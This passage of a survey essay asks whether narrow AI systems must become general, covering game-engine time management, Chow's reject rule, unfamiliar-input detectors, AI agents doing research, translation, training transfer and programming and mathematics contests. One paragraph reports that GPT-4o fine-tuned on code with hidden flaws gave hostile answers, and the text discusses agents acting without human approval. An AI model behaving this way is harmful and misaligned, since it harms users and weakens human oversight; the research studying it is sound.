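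Working out the value of a computation takes time too. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. If the reasoner is already good, perfect reasoning about reasoning would probably do worse than none, because it would take longer to reach the same answer. Short-sighted rules that consider only the immediate benefit of a computation can do better than either.

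Game programs use even simpler rules to manage their time. A program with a fixed amount of time for the whole game can divide the time left by the number of moves it is likely to have left. *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Baier and Winands, 2015) tested improvements to this rule in Orego, a Go program that simulates many continuations and plays the move it has simulated most often. The best rule stopped a search when the runner-up was unlikely to catch up. For example, if the leading move has 400 simulations, the runner-up has 90, and there is time for 300 more, the runner-up can reach only 390, so the program can stop searching and play the leading move.

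With 30 seconds per game, Orego won 25.5% of its games against another Go program when it simply divided up its time, and 39.1% with the new rule. The improvement came from planning longer searches, which was possible because many of them would end early. Stopping early didn't help by itself. The best version also took a risk by assuming that only 40% of the remaining simulations would go to the runner-up move.

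Chess engines use similar rules. Stockfish uses short formulas to set a target time and a maximum time for each move, and the maximum is never more than about 83% of its remaining time. According to NextChessMove's *Simplify time management a bit*, one version spends less time on a move if the best move it has found has stayed the same for ten rounds of search.

Baier and Winands found that their rule also helped in four other games, including Connect Four and Othello. So the rule works outside its original domain, as step 3 of the argument requires. But it only compares a few counts. Somebody still has to supply a program that can play the new game, and the researchers had to retune the rule's settings for each one.

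The hospital's scheduler could similarly record how much each ward's schedule usually improves per minute of search, then spend its ten minutes where the improvement is largest. Records from ordinary nights might be a poor guide during a flood, and a manager might divide the time better. But extra time doesn't help if a system misjudges what it finds, as KataGo did in the ring attacks.

### When to hand a case to a person

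A system that can call a person has to identify which of its answers are unreliable. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for doing this when the probability that an answer is right is known. Under this rule, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, the system should decline to answer whenever the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from declining.

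Suppose a wrong decision about a bed costs the hospital £1,000 on average, and asking a manager costs £20. If the scheduler is 95% confident, deciding alone has an expected cost of £50, so it should ask. If it is 99% confident, the expected cost is £10, so it should decide alone. The two costs are equal at 98% confidence, so the scheduler should ask whenever its confidence is lower.

This assumes that the manager is always right. If managers get 3% of these cases wrong, asking costs £50 on average once their mistakes are included, and the threshold falls to 95%. A remote agent's mistake sent a Waymo car past a school bus, so a designer should account for human error.

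Chow's rule needs only a number for confidence, and a small added model can provide one, as in AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2's confidence score, pLDDT, predicts how well each part of a structure would score when compared with the real protein. For each amino acid, the comparison finds the share of distances to nearby atoms that are correct to within 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 nanometres, then averages the four shares. For example, shares of 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% give a score of 82.5 out of 100.

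During training, AlphaFold's developers had the real structures, so they could calculate this score for each prediction. They trained a small part of the network to predict the score from AlphaFold's internal numbers, so it can also estimate the score for a protein whose structure nobody knows. Biologists generally treat predictions that score above 90 as very reliable and don't interpret the shape of regions that score below 50, many of which have no fixed shape.

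The score isn't a probability of being right, so Chow's rule doesn't apply to it directly. But a laboratory can compare past scores with experimental results and choose a cutoff that suits its costs. AlphaFold doesn't have to reason about why a prediction might be wrong for this to work.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Confidence scores can themselves be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal if the probabilities contain errors, and proposed using a different threshold for each type of answer. That can help when the errors follow a known pattern. But the pattern may be unknown for inputs unlike the training data, which are the edge cases where a warning would be most useful.

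A simple classifier can be confidently wrong because it has to divide 100% probability among the answers it was built to give. Suppose the scheduler classifies each morning's absences as either normal or a flu outbreak. On the morning of the strike, it might report a 99% chance of flu, because forty absences look even less like a normal morning. The 99% reflects only how much better flu fits than a normal morning, since the classifier has no category for a strike.

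Developers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the basic method, in which the detector scores how unusual each input is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The score can come from a formula or another trained model, and ideally the original system doesn't need retraining. Some detectors are networks trained to reproduce ordinary inputs, so a poor reproduction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. *InFeR* (2025) describes detectors for a robot navigation system that can also identify which part of the camera image triggered the flag, such as a door.

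These detectors work better on some models than on others. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 image classifiers with the same design but different training, using eight collections of unfamiliar images. A classifier's accuracy on familiar images didn't reliably predict how well the methods worked on it. So a hospital can't assume a scheduler that does better on ordinary days will also be better at flagging strange ones.

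Detection is harder still when unfamiliar situations are rare. Researchers commonly score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also uses this measure. A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one situation in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary situations. It will raise more than 50 false alarms for every correct one, and the managers may start ignoring it.

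The detector also has to measure the right thing. A detector that warned whenever the temperature approached the record in a weather model's training data would catch many of the cases in which AI forecasts do badly. A similar check on each of the hospital's inputs separately could miss the flood, because only the combination of inputs was new. No detector can flag a strike vote if the scheduler receives no information about it.

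A person who understood the hospital might notice these things, so general reasoning would be useful. But it doesn't guarantee that a system can assess its own reliability well. In Li's tests, GPT-4.1, a general model, rarely declined questions it couldn't answer, whereas the small versions of GPT-5 usually did. This suggests that declining such questions depends at least partly on specific training.

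### Improving methods by automated search

The chess robot had the goal of redesigning itself to win more games. We can ask how much intelligence it takes to improve a system, whether or not the system has such a goal.

A specialised system can sometimes improve with very little reasoning about its own reasoning. AlphaZero improved through self-play by following a fixed procedure. Developers also use automated search to choose a system's design and settings, such as the number of layers in a network or how much each training example changes its parameters. The search program proposes settings, trains a model with them, measures the result and uses it to choose the next settings.

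One common method, CMA-ES, starts with a guess and tries random variations around it. It then moves the centre of its guesses towards the variations that did best, and learns which settings should change together and how widely to search. It needs no information about what the settings mean.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of search with general language models. Each method had 24 hours of computing time to improve the training of a small language model, in five-minute trials. Most methods could change only 14 settings, but some language models could edit the training code. The scores below measure how many bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better.

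| Method | Best score (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, another classical method | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with help from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

With a fixed list of settings, the classical programs did better than the language models. Two of the language-model methods ran out of memory in about half of their trials or more, about as often as random search, even though they could see which earlier trials had failed. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) also reports that CMA-ES did slightly better on one set of numerical settings, because it found unusual combinations that the language model didn't try.

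The best method in the table combined the two, with the language model proposing settings in 30% of the trials. Newer models might also do better by themselves. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used AI models to speed up a training script. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

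People choose the range of each setting and the score to improve, and CMA-ES can't propose a fifteenth setting, however much computing power it has. If the hospital's scheduler performs badly because it has no data on the nurses' opinions, searching over the number of layers won't reveal that. Someone has to work out what is missing, find a source for it and change the system to use it. This open-ended research is the best candidate for a task that requires general reasoning.

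### General agents as AI researchers

General AI agents now do some of that research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked.

Coding agents' success depends heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's later estimates. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned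 that the increases may partly reflect changes in which tasks its researchers gave the agents.

Agents do much better than people on some problems. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, agents closed 97% of the performance gap on a research task after 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

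This work appears to be speeding up AI development as a whole. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

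Agents do worse when the task depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The parts of research that people still do largely lack a fixed score, and CMA-ES is no use without one.

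### Who has to make the improvements?

The AI systems that do open-ended research today are general models, which is some evidence that such research requires generality. But that doesn't mean the system being improved has to be general. The argument works only if the scheduler does the research itself, and an engineer or a coding agent can do it instead. For example, KataGo's developers retrained it after the ring attacks, and Waymo's engineers gave its cars information about power cuts, so both systems improved without learning to do research.

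If a defender counts the scheduler and its outside researcher as one generally intelligent system, then MYCIN and the physician using it must count as one too, yet nobody feared that MYCIN would develop new abilities by itself.

The reply is stronger when outside help would come too late. During the flood, the scheduler might need a new method within hours, while the engineers were stuck at home and half the computers were down. The hospital could keep a general coding agent on a separate machine for such emergencies. The scheduler would still be narrow, but the hospital would also own a general system and might question whether it needed both.

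## Can training on one task produce general abilities?

General models can already do things that narrow systems can't, such as research on other AI systems. Most of what they can do comes from training on one objective, predicting the next word. This looks like the best evidence that training on a single task can produce general abilities. Translation is a good case for examining this claim, because the argument that a translator needs to know about the world is more than sixty years old.

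### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked how a computer could translate the sentence "The box was in the pen." In the story, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finds it there. English readers immediately take the pen to be a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Most other languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make this choice, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

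The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that anyone can settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers. The words around "pen" don't give any sizes, so readers have to supply them.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would require a "universal encyclopedia" and called the idea "utterly chimerical". Storing facts wouldn't be enough anyway, because people also infer facts they have never stored. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five and fewer than nine.

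Bar-Hillel also warned against being impressed by partial success. Suppose a program settles the meaning of 16 words in a 20-word Russian sentence and leaves three possible translations for each of the other four. The number of possible versions falls from tens of thousands to 81, but he expected the remaining words to take many times as much effort, and a few percent of cases never to be solved.

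This is close to the first two steps of the edge-case argument. Bar-Hillel conceded that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But he thought they were enough to stop a machine without knowledge and inference from matching a qualified translator. His solution was to have a person correct the machine's translations. He didn't conclude that a good translation program would become intelligent.

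### How translation improved

Specialised neural translators learn from millions of sentences paired with their translations. By 2020 they were good enough for everyday use, but they still did badly on sentences like Bar-Hillel's. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of 1,200 items, each with a sentence and two competing translations that took common sense to choose between. The neural translators were right at most 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

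Language models, which learn from ordinary text of all kinds, did not immediately do better than dedicated translation systems. In *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Iyer, Chen and Birch (2023) tested both on English sentences containing an ambiguous word. In a sentence about a horse with a blaze between its eyes, the commercial translator DeepL translated "blaze" into Chinese as a flame, while a general model called BLOOMZ correctly translated it as a white line. Across five languages, DeepL translated the ambiguous word correctly 66% of the time on average, compared with 59% for LLaMA, a general model from Meta.

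BLOOMZ beat DeepL in Spanish (69% to 64%) and Chinese (67% to 58%). In Italian, which BLOOMZ's makers hadn't set out to cover, it scored about 49% at best, compared with DeepL's 65%. So broad training text helped only if it included enough of the language.

Even GPT-4 made mistakes of this kind. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) gives a Chinese sentence about destroying an enemy division, which GPT-4 translated as "Eat up an enemy division." The older, weaker GPT-3.5 made the same mistake on its own. But when copies of GPT-3.5 debated the translation and another copy judged the debate, they produced "Eliminate an enemy division," so the model already had the knowledge it needed but had failed to use it.

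Farrell (2024), a professional translator, tried Bar-Hillel's story and reports in *You, human* that GPT-4 translated "pen" into Italian as a writing pen. Google Translate and DeepL both chose a word for an enclosure, such as a sheep pen. Farrell doubts that their choice reflects any grasp of size, and points out that the story is ambiguous even for people, since John might live on a farm. One sentence isn't enough to show which kind of system is better, but GPT-4's error shows that general models weren't yet reliable on the most famous example in the field.

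They have improved a lot since then. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can pick the right dictionary sense of a word in context, which is the problem Bar-Hillel described. The best general model was right 95.6% of the time. Specialised systems had stayed between about 79% and 83% for years, though on an older test with more errors in its answer key. The models also chose from a list of senses, which is easier than translating. In a contest that tested full translation, human judges rated a general model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, best overall (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

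Bar-Hillel seems to have been right that good translation depends on knowledge of the world, but he underestimated how much of it a program could learn from text. The source of that knowledge matters for the edge-case argument. The specialised translators didn't become general as they improved. They kept struggling with rare meanings, and the systems that eventually did better had learned from much broader text.

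A narrow system can also benefit from this knowledge without becoming general. Philippov and colleagues used general models to correct the labels in an old training collection, then trained a small network on the result. The network can only match words to senses. It scored 90.5% on their new test, but this may overstate its ability because the same AI model helped prepare both the training labels and the test. On the older test it scored 83.6%, slightly above the usual range for specialised systems.

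### Why predicting the next word rewards broad knowledge

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the word that actually comes next had probability p, the model receives a penalty of

−log₂ p

bits, and training adjusts its parameters to make such penalties smaller. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

Suppose Bar-Hillel's story continues with "John climbed in beside it." A model that has learned that playpens are big enough for children might give "climbed" a probability of 20%, for a penalty of 2.3 bits, while one that hasn't might give it 1%, for a penalty of 6.6 bits. Nobody has to make learning about playpens an explicit goal, because that knowledge improves the model's predictions.

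A single training objective can include a huge number of tasks. The next text in a language model's training data could be a chess game, a court judgment or a recipe. The same formula sets the penalty for prediction errors in each case, but reducing that penalty depends on different knowledge. Predicting the rest of a chess game requires some knowledge of chess, and predicting a nurse's reply to a manager who has cancelled her leave requires some knowledge of nurses.

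However, rare knowledge lowers the average penalty very little. If knowing about playpens saves 4.3 bits once in every million words, it lowers the penalty by about 0.000004 bits per word, while grammar helps with almost every sentence. We would therefore expect models to learn common patterns first and to need more training and more parameters to learn rare ones. Li's finding that larger models answer more obscure questions fits this.

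Specialised translators don't develop the general abilities that language models do, even though they also predict one word at a time and train on sentences about many subjects. This is probably because they can see the original sentence. To finish a French sentence about the capital of Australia, a language model must know that the capital is Canberra, whereas a translator can take the name from the English version. World knowledge helps a translator mainly when the original is ambiguous, which doesn't happen often. Broad data is much less useful if a system can do well on its training objective without learning what the data is about.

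### A transformer that saw only chess

Language models are transformers, but a transformer can also be very narrow. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, researchers at Google DeepMind took positions from 10 million chess games and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them 15.3 billion examples. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these estimates, then had it play whichever move it rated highest, without searching ahead.

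The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Like Leela's network, it accepts only chess positions as input, so it can't perform other tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, could also play chess. Its rating in games against other programs was 1755, compared with 2299 for the chess network, and it solved 66.5% of the puzzles. Even a far smaller chess transformer, with 9 million parameters, was stronger than the language model. But the language model could also write a letter or explain a recipe.

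The breadth of the data may not explain the whole difference, because the two systems also had different objectives, predicting the value of moves in one case and words in the other. The DeepMind researchers varied the objective by training some networks to evaluate positions and others to name Stockfish's preferred move, but these networks could also only play chess.

For a closer comparison, Adam Karvonen trained a small language model in 2024 only on written records of chess games. The model was trained to predict the next character, which is essentially a language model's usual objective. It learned to play, track the pieces, and estimate how good the players were. So it learned something about people, but only the part that helps to predict chess moves.

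In these cases, changing the objective did not make a network trained on chess any broader. This suggests that breadth of data matters more than the form of the objective, though the translators show that the objective also matters. It also makes language models weaker evidence for the edge-case argument, because they were never narrow, even though they have a single objective.

### Further training on mathematics or code

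Researchers have looked more directly for transfer, or better performance in one domain after training in another, by training a finished language model further on one subject and testing it on others. They have used two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

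Whether training on one task improves performance on others seems to depend heavily on the training method. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics hadn't improved much in other subjects. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a general model from Alibaba, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's performance in other domains, while imitation often weakened some of its general abilities. Imitation also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

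Tianzhe Chu and colleagues found a similar difference in 2025 when they changed the rules of two tasks after training. In one, a model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model learned to navigate streets using compass directions and then had to use directions such as left and right. The figures below are for text-only versions of the tasks.

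| Task with changed rules | Before further training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, correct answers | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

After imitation training, the model could hardly navigate under the new rules, seemingly because it relied too heavily on the old ones. One plausible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning starts from solutions the model can already produce and makes the good ones more common, whereas imitation pushes the model towards someone else's solutions, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right.

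However, a card game with new rules is still very similar to the original. Tian Xie and colleagues tested transfer between less similar tasks. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 logic puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition more than doubled, though from a low starting point. Both tasks involve long chains of deduction, so they may require many of the same skills.

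Imitation can have wide effects too. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This was a change in behaviour and not a new ability, but it shows that the effects of training on one narrow task can spread beyond that task.

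All of these models were already broad before the extra training. Qwen3, for example, had learned from about 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages and dialects. Further training may mostly have made it better at using what it had already learned. Rulin Shao and colleagues found evidence for this with an earlier Qwen model that already specialised in mathematics. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by 29.1 percentage points, and rewards given at random raised it by 21.4 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from other families.

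These experiments therefore support a limited version of the training-pressure reading, in which practice in one domain makes a general model better in some other domains. They don't test the original version, which is about networks without broad training. The chess and Sokoban networks are of this kind, and their planning was specific to their games.

### One mechanism or many?

The last step of the edge-case argument is to conclude that a system has general intelligence because some of its machinery works outside its domain. This is reasonable if general intelligence is a single mechanism, since part of it can't be present without the rest. But if general intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, a system could have a few without the others.

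Thane Ruthenis defends the first view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, partly by analogy with computers. A machine that meets a fairly simple condition, called Turing-completeness, can run any program if it has enough memory, and a machine that falls just short of the condition can't. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is similarly all-or-nothing, and describes it as an algorithm that can take any new concept and work out how to use it without much trial and error. For example, someone who has just heard the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre square is valuable before playing a game.

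Ruthenis argued in 2023 that language models lacked this algorithm, even though they could handle new information. If a prompt defines a made-up word as −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, a model answers 2. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a ready-made procedure with a slot for a variable's name, and that this procedure is part of a larger one for solving equations, which is part of a still larger one for mathematics. With enough such procedures, a model could handle almost any request without developing a new one. Ruthenis admits that it would be very hard to tell such a system from a weak general intelligence by its behaviour.

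A reader objected that the computer analogy may support the opposite conclusion. Even very simple machines are Turing-complete. If the threshold for intelligence is similarly low, AI systems may have passed it decades ago, and the improvements since then would have come from accumulating knowledge and skills.

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2014 that general intelligence might be partly a myth. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, he notes that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. But a correlation between abilities in people doesn't mean one mechanism produces them all, and machines need not show the same correlation.

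Armstrong illustrates this with an imaginary AI that has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored out of 100. Its power is the three scores multiplied together, which favours balance. Suppose a system with scores of 10, 10 and 10 takes as much effort to build as one with 100, 5 and 5. The balanced system has a power of 1,000 and the specialist has 2,500, so the specialist is better to build. Combining two specialists might not help. If a social specialist and a spatial specialist interfere with each other so badly that the combined system scores only 21, 21 and 5, its power is 2,205, less than the 2,500 each had alone.

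One reader replied that evolution seems to have favoured generality, since humans can learn chemical engineering or programming and no specialised species evolved to do either. Another suggested as a compromise that the closest thing to general intelligence is a mechanism for acquiring skills. It wouldn't be good at much by itself, but it could produce specialised abilities as needed.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, treats general intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions. Recognising objects in a cluttered room and solving verbal puzzles both take intelligence, but there is no obvious reason to think that one ability underlies both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that any overall score would depend on an arbitrary choice of how much each task counts. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman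 skills with mistakes that few people would make, so neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score would prove whether a system has general intelligence.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* goes further and argues that even people are not general. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, who is bad at chess by computer standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that people never have unlimited amounts of these, and that under real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. It uses the same argument to predict that unrelated tasks will compete for a neural network's capacity and make it worse at each of them. It supports this prediction with earlier research rather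 than a new experiment.

The transfer experiments make some versions of these views harder to defend, but they don't settle which view is right. If one mechanism did all the reasoning, we might expect any training that improved a model's mathematics to improve its reasoning elsewhere. Reinforcement learning sometimes had this effect, but training by imitation often didn't. Ruthenis could reply that language models don't have the mechanism yet, and that mathematics and logic puzzles merely share some procedures. If so, experiments on these models can't be evidence for or against such a mechanism.

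Ruthenis's view also implies something easier to check, that a system without the algorithm can't contribute new research results. General AI agents now do some research with little human help. Either these agents have acquired the algorithm without anyone identifying it, as Ruthenis feared might happen, or useful research doesn't require it.

The view that intelligence is a collection of abilities fits the uneven pattern of transfer better. Practice on logic puzzles should help with mathematics if both depend on careful deduction, but it needn't help with recognising faces. However, this view can too easily explain any result afterwards by naming a skill that two tasks share. A fair test would have to specify the shared skills in advance, as Michaud and colleagues could when they built a hard task out of easier ones. Huan's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that tasks compete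 for capacity, because a model trained only on mathematics got better at other subjects when it was trained with reinforcement learning.

The dispute affects how people should test specialised systems. If general intelligence is one mechanism, a protein model that solved a single problem far outside biology would give testers reason to worry about what else it might do. If it is a collection of abilities, that success would be little evidence of whether the model could also deceive someone or write a computer virus, so testers would have to check for each dangerous ability separately.

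## Are specialised systems being replaced by general ones?

General systems could replace specialised ones even if no narrow system ever becomes general, because replacement depends on what people build and buy. Gwern Branwen and Eric Drexler set out opposing views on this in the 2010s.

### Tools against agents

One proposal is that developers build only "tool" AIs, like the planning tool Armstrong discussed, which leave every action to people. An agent acts on its own conclusions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Branwen responds to this proposal and argues that agents will beat tools commercially and will also be more intelligent.

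The commercial argument is that people are slow. If a program takes ten minutes to produce a schedule and a manager takes ten minutes to approve it, making the program instant would only halve the total time. As the AI improves, the person causes a growing share of the delay and eventually of the mistakes. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

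The argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the smallest effective dose of a drug, in whole milligrams up to 1,000. A system that learns from randomly chosen doses might need hundreds of results to find it exactly. One that chooses the doses can start at 500, then test 250 or 750, and keep halving the range until it finds the answer after about ten tests. Similarly, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned from records of human games but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

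Branwen adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no actions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent can learn when acting doesn't help, and it leaves out the damage a wrong action can do. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

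However, an agent can be as narrow as a thermostat, while a chatbot that can only answer questions may have very broad abilities. So Branwen's argument gives owners a reason to stop requiring human approval, but not to use one broad system instead of many narrow ones.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that many bounded services could together do everything people want from a general agent. One service might translate documents, another check bridge designs, and others would develop new services. A hospital that needed a flood planner would ask the development services to build one, then test it before using it. Drexler called this model "comprehensive AI services" and saw little extra value in an agent that improves itself.

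Separating development from use has practical advantages. Developers can test a finished product for a long time without it changing, and they can combine data from many copies, as companies do with fleets of self-driving cars. The product also doesn't need to contain everything used to make it.

A service can still have broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. The system would only turn one text into another, and optimising it for quality and efficiency would focus all that knowledge on translation. In the terms used earlier, it would be broad in its training data but narrow in its goal and actions.

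Drexler also replies to the claim that people slow everything down. He argues that developers need human guidance to find out what a product should do, so removing people would make the product worse. This is convincing when developers have months to build a hospital scheduler, but less so when the scheduler has ten minutes to respond to a flood.

In Drexler's model, the services together would be a general problem-solver even if no single service was, because some of them could build whatever program was missing. The model therefore still includes general intelligence, but divides it among many services. The services that develop others may need very broad abilities, and general AI models now do a growing share of that development work.

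Developers also have a reason to put many services into one model. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.1 Pro jointly across "hundreds of downstream domains", including coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot claims the best score of any model, 64.4, on a test of financial analysis using scanned documents. A bank can use this model to assist its financial analysts without anyone training a separate model for finance.

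### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) allows a fairly direct comparison between specialised and general systems. Contestants write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each, with up to 50 submissions per problem.

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 contest by training its general model o1 further on programming and adding a hand-designed selection procedure, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, ran them on random inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups to decide what to submit. It scored 213 points, close to the middle of the human field.

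OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model. Without any procedure designed for the contest, o3 scored 396 points, enough for a gold medal. It had also learned to check its work. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow, simple program for the same problem and compared the answers.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because o3 was also trained with more reinforcement learning. Specialisation raised o1's rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1673 to 2214. The newer, general o3 reached 2724, but a specialised version of it might have done better still.

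Specialised systems did well again in 2026. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of Nvidia's general models further on programming problems. They also developed GenCorrect, a procedure with five rounds. In each round, a model writes up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses the marks to guide the next round. They adapted the larger model further for the 2026 contest, where it beat the best human contestant's score of 498 points.

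| Contest | System | Score out of 600 | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-ioi (specialised) | 213 | about 360 |
| 2024 | o3 (general) | 396 | about 360 |
| 2025 | Nemotron-3-Nano-CC (specialised) | 468 | 438 |
| 2025 | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC (specialised) | 502 | 438 |
| 2026 | Ultra-CC, adapted for the contest | 535 | 361 |

Much of this success came from GenCorrect. When each model wrote only one program per problem, the larger specialised model scored 50.7% on the 2025 contest, up from 45.5% before its extra training, while GLM-5.2, a general model from another company, scored 66.0%. GLM-5.2 might have beaten the specialised models if it had used a procedure like GenCorrect. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had already reached the 2025 gold-medal standard by adding such a procedure to a general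 model, gpt-oss-120b.

Specialisation helped the smaller model more, raising its single-program score from 21.7% to 48.5%. That is slightly higher than the larger model scored before its own extra training, even though the smaller model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time and the larger one uses 55 billion. A company that needs a huge number of short programs might therefore choose the small specialised model.

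But neither of these models is narrow in the way a chess network is. Both started out as general models, and another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the worked solutions they learned from. In these contests, builders specialise a general model, a newer general model outperforms it, and then someone specialises a newer model.

### Mathematics and medicine

The International Mathematical Olympiad shows a similar shift. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

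At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental general model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits. Google had given its model some extra mathematical training, so its result can't be credited entirely to general ability. Specialised systems hadn't disappeared. Aristotle, which Harmonic built to write formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems.

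By 2026 the contest had become too easy to distinguish between the best systems. In July, AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores. The 2025 results remain more useful for this comparison because several kinds of system attempted the same problems and none got a perfect score.

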